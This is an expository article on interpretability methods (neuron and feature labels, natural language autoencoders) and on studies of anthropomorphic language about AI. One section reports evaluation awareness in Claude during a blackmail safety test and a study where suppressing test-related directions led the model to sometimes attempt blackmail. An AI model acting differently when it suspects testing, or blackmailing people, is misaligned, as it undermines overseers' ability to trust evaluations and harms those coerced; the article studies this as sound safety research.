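*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. On new sentences, the neurons were active on only 64% of the words and phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of those that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

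The labels did contain some information. Their F1 score, which combines the two percentages, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. But within this group, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't mean a more accurate label.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original method scored labels on ten passages, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Few random passages contain "2001", so the mistake will usually go unnoticed.

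They also used interchange interventions to test whether the model used the neurons as their labels suggested. On tasks such as naming capitals and changing a verb's tense, neurons chosen by their labels affected the answers about as much as random neurons did. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. These results are for single neurons in an old model, and features may do better because they are less likely to mix unrelated concepts.

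Newer scores also have problems. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing scores for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. Passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens when the feature was inactive and 1.9 when it was active. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, was right 96.9% of the time with both kinds of passage weighted equally. The language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

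Chen found no sign that the language models used this shortcut, and didn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. In a test without such clues, one model's predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.331 when it was given the real labels and at 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The labels therefore helped, but a fuzzing score of 84% gives little indication of how much.

### Coffee, coffins and climate change

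A feature in layer 29 of Llama has the label "references to coffee", but it is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* confirmed this by suppressing the feature while the model continued a sentence about a funeral. Llama then used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Similarly, a feature labelled as being about Morocco is active on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

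These labels are the same sort of mistake as saying that a head "checks sums" when it matches digits. They attribute a concept to a part that responds to something much simpler, and the simpler description predicts cases that the label gets wrong.

Some labels don't distinguish their features from others. Llama's layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee. Ten terms were chosen to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture. For three of the five labels, a different feature responded to the terms more strongly than the feature with that label. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

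The study picked out these examples, so they don't show how common bad labels are. Kim and colleagues separate bad labels where the explainer missed a pattern from those where the feature has no coherent pattern to describe. "Tokens that contain 'coff'" would probably be a good label for the coffin feature, but rewording the label may not help with a feature that is active almost everywhere. Kim and colleagues compare labels from three explainers and have people review selected cases, since the explainers may share biases.

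### A feature for doubt

Suppose a feature is active on passages with words like "unsure" and "perhaps", and an explainer labels it "the model doubts its answer". The explainer was given only texts that activate the feature, and no information about how the feature affects the model's answers. The label therefore goes beyond the evidence, even if it turns out to be right.

Such a feature could represent at least three different things:

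| Possible meaning | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Doubt as a topic | The feature is active on "*Hamlet* is a play about doubt", even if nobody in the conversation is unsure of anything |
| The user's doubt | It is active when the user writes "I'm not sure this is right", but not when the user asks a confident question about *Hamlet* |
| A state that makes the model hedge | Suppressing it makes the model's answers to ordinary questions more confident |

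Researchers can separate the topic from the user's doubt by keeping the topic the same and changing who is unsure. They have to intervene on the feature to find out whether it controls the model's own hedging.

The choice of outcome also matters. Llama has a feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness". When the researchers strengthened it, Llama continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a sad story. This shows that the feature affects the output, but a feature for sadness as a topic would have the same effect. Similarly, strengthening the coffee feature makes Llama write about coffee, but this isn't evidence that Llama wants coffee.

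A better test of whether the feature represents doubt would measure how often the model declines to answer, or how much probability it gives to its first choice, rather than how often it writes "perhaps". Suppressing the feature where it is normally active would also be more informative than forcing it to an unusually high value. If the feature passed these tests, "doubt" could be shorthand for a state that lowers the model's confidence. We would still need to know how the model computes when to enter that state.

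### Letting the explainer run experiments

An explainer can also design its own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that studied the components of six published circuits. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts, and it ran about 14 such operations per component. Its explanations agreed with the published ones fairly often, but no more often than those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

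Agreement with published explanations was a poor test of Claude's explanations. One attention head in a small model had the published label "previous-token head", but in ordinary text it gave its highest weight to the previous token only 42% of the time. Claude had also memorised GPT-2's name circuit and could list the circuit's heads and their supposed functions without running anything. Its explanations got much worse when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results, so it didn't rely entirely on memory.

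Another test, which uses no labels, is to exchange the weights of two heads. If the heads do the same job, the model's predictions should hardly change. By this measure, the groups of heads that human experts had found were much more coherent than random groups in all five circuits tested. The test can support the claim that several heads belong together, but not the name that researchers give the group.

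### Turning one activation into text

A feature label has to fit many texts, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.). An NLA has two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives a vector from the residual stream, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs. The *activation reconstructor* estimates the original vector from those paragraphs alone.

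Training rewards the pair for making the reconstructed vector ĥ close to the original h. The researchers report how well this works as:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean h‖²)

The fraction of variance explained would be 0 for always guessing the mean vector and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If the average squared distance from the mean is 1 and the average squared error is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

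Without further training, a copy of Claude can't interpret a vector from its own middle layers when given it in place of a word, so the verbalizer at first writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts. They told Opus to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage, and they acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The summaries can therefore introduce agentive language before the verbalizer has learned anything from the activations, and the researchers say that the summaries' style persists through later training.

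The researchers tested some of the descriptions by editing them. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the line about a man who grabbed a carrot, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made similar changes elsewhere in the description, turned both versions into vectors, and added the difference to Opus's activation. When the added vector was strong enough, the model's next line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time or more. However, the edited text contained those words, so the vector may simply have made the model more likely to produce them.

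Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt gave a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always chose an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers much more often. The edit changed what the model did without giving it the answer, which is the kind of evidence required to support a label about doubt. But the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

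### What good reconstruction shows

If the reconstruction is good, the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a false sentence can also carry this information. For example, a verbalizer might mention King Jungjong whenever a passage is about Korea's Joseon dynasty, even if the passage doesn't mention him. The reconstructor can learn to treat "Jungjong" as a sign of the dynasty, so the false claim helps it reconstruct the activation.

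Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the information is in the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because consistently false descriptions would also pass these tests.

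They also report several findings about errors:

- Claims about the theme of a passage are true more often than claims about names or quotations.
- The verbalizer makes false claims at a substantial rate, which stays roughly the same while reconstruction improves.
- Deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to check a single claim.
- Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

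Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that invented claims became more common in open models as the usual training went on. They limited the increase by training on the range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single activation.

The listed findings all concern claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against that text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong in the same way and are harder to verify. It recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming them by other methods. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audits the reconstruction test, also applies "faithfulness" only to individual claims, not to whether a description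 captures the model's later computation.

### "This feels like a constructed scenario"

In a safety test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, one description included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Claude wrote nothing like this in its answer. Anthropic reports similar signs of "evaluation awareness" on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

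Some of these signs are better evidence that the model recognised a topic than that it suspected a test. One description counted as a sign of awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which could just mean that the problem resembles others in the training data. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

The researchers have better evidence that the descriptions reflect something about testing. When they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate of apparent awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, though several differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested also changed the rate in the expected direction. They caution that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

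These experiments show that the descriptions change when the activations do. They don't show whether a suspicion affects Claude's behaviour. Testing that requires changing the activation and observing what Claude does. In a similar test, the Jacobian lens study removed directions for words such as "fake" from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then sometimes attempted blackmail.

Descriptions can be useful even when nobody has settled such questions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer untranslated. These examples support the researchers' hypothesis about the source of the behaviour, but they don't support every detail of the descriptions.

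### Whether the describer is a homunculus

Any use of one language model to explain another may seem to be a homunculus error. The verbalizer takes Claude's activations as input and outputs a description of what they mean, much as the viewer in the Cartesian theatre looks at images in the brain. It also understands language, which is one of the abilities we want to explain.

The best reply to the charge of regress is that the describer is an instrument, not part of the mechanism. Claude produces the same answers whether or not anyone runs an NLA on its activations. A biologist uses her eyes to study how frogs see, but her explanation of frog vision doesn't include her eyes, so no regress begins. The same would be true if she studied human vision, so it doesn't matter that the verbalizer started as a copy of Claude.

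Comparing the language model to a microscope answers the charge of circular explanation, but not doubts about the model's reliability. We understand how a microscope forms an image much better than we understand how a language model writes a label. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) notes that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns rather than a good label. Kim and colleagues call the process "self-referential" when language models both write and grade the labels. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing labels on new texts and with interventions, as Huang and colleagues did.

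Researchers can also credit a model with computation that their instrument performed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation represented only "exam question" and "multiple choice", the verbalizer might add that the model suspects it is being tested. The verbalizer would then have made that inference, just as the overly flexible map did the addition in the adder example.

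People can still make a homunculus error when they use the description. "Claude suspects a test" may be a true and useful report, but offering it as the explanation of how Claude recognises tests only restates the ability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't currently reveal the algorithms a model uses, so that explanation has to come from other methods.

Whether the instrument reply works also depends on what we are trying to explain. When Claude itself reports an injected concept, the process that produces the report is part of Claude. It would be a homunculus error to explain that ability by saying that Claude contains a verbalizer that reads its activations, unless we also explained how the verbalizer works.

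## How common agent-like language is, and what the counts measure

To measure how often researchers describe language models as if they were agents, Ibrahim and Cheng ran a program over about 200,000 research abstracts. Their results cover all kinds of anthropomorphic language, much of which has nothing to do with explaining a model by its parts.

### He, she or it

The program computes a score that Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AnthroScore*. It exploits the fact that English speakers usually call people "he" or "she" and things "it". In each sentence that mentions a model or system, the program hides the mention. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, then gives a probability for each word that could go in the gap. The score for the sentence is:

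A = log( probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it" )

In one high-scoring sentence, "the system must decide whether to admit" a job or reject it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when "the system" is hidden, RoBERTa assigns "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.06 and "it" a probability of 0.03. The ratio is 2, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 0.69. A score of 0 means that both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. Most sentences about software score far lower. The average in a random sample was −3.28, so "it" was typically about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

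To validate the score, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing their scores. The sentences they labelled anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. But the score depends on which pronoun fits the gap, which may not match what the sentence claims. One high-scoring example, "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes", denies that models think. A sentence about AI models that can mimic human cognition is among the low-scoring examples.

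### The rise in abstracts

Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above 0. They applied this rule to computer science papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, and to the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research.

| Abstracts | Period | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158,847 arXiv papers that mention a "system", "network" or "model" | January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
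| arXiv papers on large language models | January 2023 to December 2024 | just over 40% | 48% |
| 41,836 papers in the ACL Anthology | 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

The arXiv percentages come from the paper's text and don't match its graph. The graph's vertical axis runs only from 12% to 30%, so none of the four percentages would fit on it, and the plotted data end in October 2024 instead of December. The graph's lower values seem more plausible, because Cheng and colleagues had found more anthropomorphism in ACL papers than in other areas of research. It would be odd for computer science as a whole to be at 34% in January 2023 when ACL papers had reached only 11% the year before, though differences between the two collections might explain part of the gap. Both the text and the graph show that the share rose.

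In the ACL Anthology, papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had some of the highest rates. Papers on syntax and semantics had some of the lowest. Ibrahim and Cheng connect the high rates to those fields' growing focus on large language models.

Interpretability papers are often about whether a model knows or understands something, and a paper can get a high score even if the answer is no, as with the sentence about models that don't think. So we can't conclude from the score that interpretability researchers are especially prone to homunculus errors.

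The target words are names for whole systems, so a sentence whose subject is "these heads" or "this feature" gets no score unless it also mentions a model. The program also stops at the abstract, which has little room to explain what a model's components do. Some homunculus errors, such as the one about a "language-identification module", contain no human-like words.

Even with "head" on the list of target words, the program couldn't distinguish shorthand from an error. It would give "the head checks the sum" the same score whether the paper derives the checking from the head's weights or offers no further explanation. The percentages therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how common homunculus errors are.

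Ibrahim and Cheng also list the 20 verbs that most distinguish sentences scoring above 1 from those scoring below −1. The list includes "understand", "mislead" and "hallucinate", but also "train", "prompt", "achieve" and "require". It is accurate to say that researchers trained a model. "Train" and "prompt" may go with high scores because people also train and prompt each other. "Check", "decide", "notice", "plan" and "know" aren't on the list.

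### What people make of "learn"

Human readers can take account of meaning, which a pronoun test can't. For *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) had students sort 4,340 claims from 2022 ACL abstracts and from news articles about AI into three categories. "We trained the model on the dataset" is not anthropomorphic. "The model learnt the class labels" is ambiguous, because an expert would take "learnt" as a metaphor and a lay reader might not. "The model understands" is explicitly anthropomorphic, as are "says" and "knows".

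| | ACL abstracts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| No anthropomorphic claims | 36.0% | 12.2% |
| Ambiguous claims, but no explicit ones | 51.4% | 40.8% |
| At least one explicit claim | 12.6% | 46.9% |

The share of anthropomorphic ACL abstracts is either 64% or about 13%, depending on whether words like "learn" and "predict" count. (The paper's summary gives 74%, but its table adds up to 64%.) The lower figure is close to the 11% that Ibrahim and Cheng found for 2022, but this is probably a coincidence. When Shardlow and colleagues ran AnthroScore on some of the abstracts they had labelled, its scores correlated with the labels at only 0.19.

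They also trained a model on the labels and used it to score 44,870 other abstracts from 1990 to 2023. The average score rose at every conference they examined. As a check, four of the researchers read 100 of these abstracts without seeing the scores. They found anthropomorphism in 51% of their readings of the highest-scoring quarter and 13% of those of the lowest. The scores therefore track anthropomorphism to some extent, but about half of the readings of the highest-scoring quarter found none.

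Classifying single sentences is also difficult. The best classifier in *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) had an F1 score of 0.564. A classifier would get about this score if it found 56% of the anthropomorphic sentences and was right about 56% of the sentences it flagged. Words that tended to go with the human labels included "learn", "achieve", "predict" and even "can".

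In machine learning, "learn" normally means that training adjusted the model's weights to reduce its errors, and "predict" means that the model computed an output. Both words refer to well-understood mechanisms, so much of the anthropomorphism counted in these studies may be harmless shorthand.

Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025), in *AnthroSet*, tried to make judgements about anthropomorphic language more systematic. They collected 600 passages that mention AI systems and gave annotators a decision tree. If a word such as "learn" has a technical meaning, the annotator checks whether the context presents the AI as a thinker or as a tool. One of the examples of anthropomorphic language is a sentence in which language models "collaboratively learn from each other". The annotators labelled 49% of the passages anthropomorphic, 29% not anthropomorphic and 22% inconclusive. These shares don't show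 how common anthropomorphic language is, because the researchers chose most of the passages for containing a word that might be anthropomorphic.

To measure agreement, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 70% of sentences and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1. Two other annotators each relabelled part of the main annotator's sample.

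| | All sentences | Without sentences that either person called inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Second sample, with more borderline cases | 0.22 | 0.60 |

All of these annotators had expertise in linguistics. They mostly agreed on whether a clear case was anthropomorphic, but agreed less on which cases were clear. The two researchers who validated AnthroScore reached a kappa of 0.87, but only after two rounds of labelling. Shardlow and colleagues chose not to calculate kappa because they think readers can reasonably differ on what counts as anthropomorphic.

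AnthroScore found only 11% to 15% of the anthropomorphic verbs and adjectives in AnthroSet, although everything it flagged was anthropomorphic. One reason is that it hides the whole phrase around the target word, so in "conscious AI systems" it hides "conscious" too. The test was somewhat harsh, since Lonke and colleagues required a score above 1 and Ibrahim and Cheng require only a score above 0. Even so, the result suggests that AnthroScore misses a great deal of anthropomorphic language and is more useful for comparing years than for estimating how much there is.

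### Whether the wording changes what readers think

Critics of anthropomorphic language often assume that it misleads people. In the experiments that test this, the effects are small or inconsistent.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, gave 954 people short descriptions of invented products. The products came in pairs, such as two recommender systems, and the researchers randomly chose which one to describe in human-like terms. Participants said which one they would trust more, or which would give better results. Overall, they were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description.

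In one exception, from the first of two studies, 185 of 323 people (57%) trusted the recommender system whose description presented it as a thinker. But the effect depended on the product and on the kind of human-like language. When participants explained their choices, they mentioned factors such as the stakes and whether a human was involved.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts on 815 people. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants gave their views on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

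The researchers compared the groups with Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they pooled texts about language models with texts about recommender systems, 12 of the 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The other, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven measures favoured no difference, five were inconclusive, and the one about teachers weakly favoured an effect.

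A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI and came to see its effect on society much less favourably, so a single reading session can change people's views. But these articles argued for a conclusion, while the other texts differed from each other only in wording. Hou and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter if people encounter agent-like language every day for years.

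Wording may have more influence on blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), Petersen and Almor had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose medical advice put people in hospital. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the other, which presented Dr. A.I. as a tool, the program generated the recommendation. Average blame for the AI was almost the same in both versions, at 49.9 and 49.1 on a scale of 1 to 100. But students with little experience of AI blamed it more in the first version, while more experienced students did not.

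Petersen and Almor conclude that experience protects people from the effect of agentive wording, but their results for the company that made Dr. A.I. fit this less well. In their statistical model, agentive wording reduced the company's share of the blame, especially among experienced students. The simple averages went slightly the other way, with 72 for the agentive version and 69 for the other. With 122 participants and p-values of about 0.03, these results need replication.

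*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* found a clearer effect. Participants gave an AI more responsibility for a work of art when the text described it as an artist rather than as a human artist's tool. But the two descriptions gave the AI different roles, so they differed in more than a verb.

None of these experiments tested whether readers understood how a system works, which is what a homunculus error would distort. A more relevant experiment could use the small models that judge a sum by matching digits. One group would read that certain heads "check the answer", and another that these heads respond to whether two digits are the same. Both groups would then predict whether the model would flag an error in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples". If the first group more often expected it to, the word "check" would have misled them about the mechanism, even if it had no effect on their trust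 in AI.

### The case for rewording

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) urge journalists and researchers to stop using anthropomorphic terms, and cite McDermott's warning against naming a program loop UNDERSTAND. They argue that such terms oversell AI systems and obscure the people responsible for them. They prefer to describe what a system is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", because "good at" suggests that the system has skills.

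Inie and Bender have also written a longer proposal with Peter Zukerman. Glessmer, in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, lists some of its suggestions:

- "image labeling" instead of "image recognition"
- "output" instead of "answer"
- "the students used ChatGPT" instead of "ChatGPT assisted students"

The reader experiments, including the one Inie worked on, only weakly support the claim that anthropomorphic wording makes people trust AI more. But accuracy is a good reason to reword a sentence even if readers' trust doesn't change.

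Rewording achieves less for explanations of components. Saying that a head "labels" errors instead of "recognising" them still doesn't explain how the head distinguishes wrong sums from correct ones. Writers also can't always move the action to a person, as the sentence about students does, because no user decides when an attention head should act. Bender and Inie's advice to specify inputs and outputs may be the part of their proposal most useful for interpretability. For example, "This head gives a high weight when two digits match" specifies both, and mostly explains what "check" means.

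Ibrahim and Cheng don't want researchers to give up anthropomorphic language. They say that it makes complex systems easier to discuss and that comparisons with people have led to advances such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But they argue that researchers rely too heavily on such comparisons and neglect alternatives. For example, a model's reasoning doesn't have to be in words, and some researchers have instead fed its final vector back in as the next input.

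On this view, the assumptions behind a word matter more than the word. That seems right for interpretability too. A researcher who suspects that a model "checks" sums has a reason to test it on repeated mistakes, and can learn something if the model fails. The verb causes trouble when researchers use it instead of running that test. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend a similar middle course, describing AI in terms of specific capacities that the systems have demonstrated.

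### Counting the errors directly

None of these studies counts homunculus errors in interpretability papers. A study that did would have to examine what each paper explains as well as which words it uses.

Researchers could choose 200 interpretability papers at random and take two claims from each about what a model or one of its components does. They should draw from all such claims, not just those with agentive verbs, so as not to miss cases like the "language-identification module". Two people who know the field would then code each claim independently, recording:

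1. the verb or noun that names the function
2. whether the claim is about a component or the whole model
3. which ability, if any, the claim is supposed to explain
4. whether the paper, or one that it cites, describes a mechanism in simpler terms, says that the mechanism is unknown, or does neither

In the coding, a claim would count as a homunculus error if it explained an ability by attributing that ability to a component, unless the paper described a mechanism or said that one was missing.

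| Claim | About | Mechanism | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads "scan the context" for earlier copies of a token | component | multiplication of queries and keys | shorthand |
| Models may contain an "anomaly detection mechanism" | component | presented as a guess about what to look for | declared placeholder |
| An LLM's internal state "knows when it's lying" | component | none for how the model separates true statements from false ones | possible error |
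| Claude 3.5 Haiku can "know the extent of its own knowledge" | whole model | partly described | not counted |

The third claim comes from a title, which may report a finding without trying to explain anything, so it is only a possible error. Coders would probably disagree most often about cases like this. The study should therefore report a separate kappa for each question, calculated before the coders discuss their answers. AnthroSet suggests also reporting results with and without borderline cases.

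The verb could influence the coders. To reduce this risk, the researchers could replace it with a neutral label, as in "head A does F", and ask the coders to explain F using the paper. If they can do so only by going back to a word like "check", the paper probably hasn't described a mechanism.

A sample of 400 claims would be large enough for a rough estimate. If 20 of them (5%) were errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 7%. The interval would be somewhat wider if claims from the same paper tended to have the same faults. Coding each abstract separately from the full paper would also show how often an apparent error in the abstract is shorthand for a mechanism the paper describes later.
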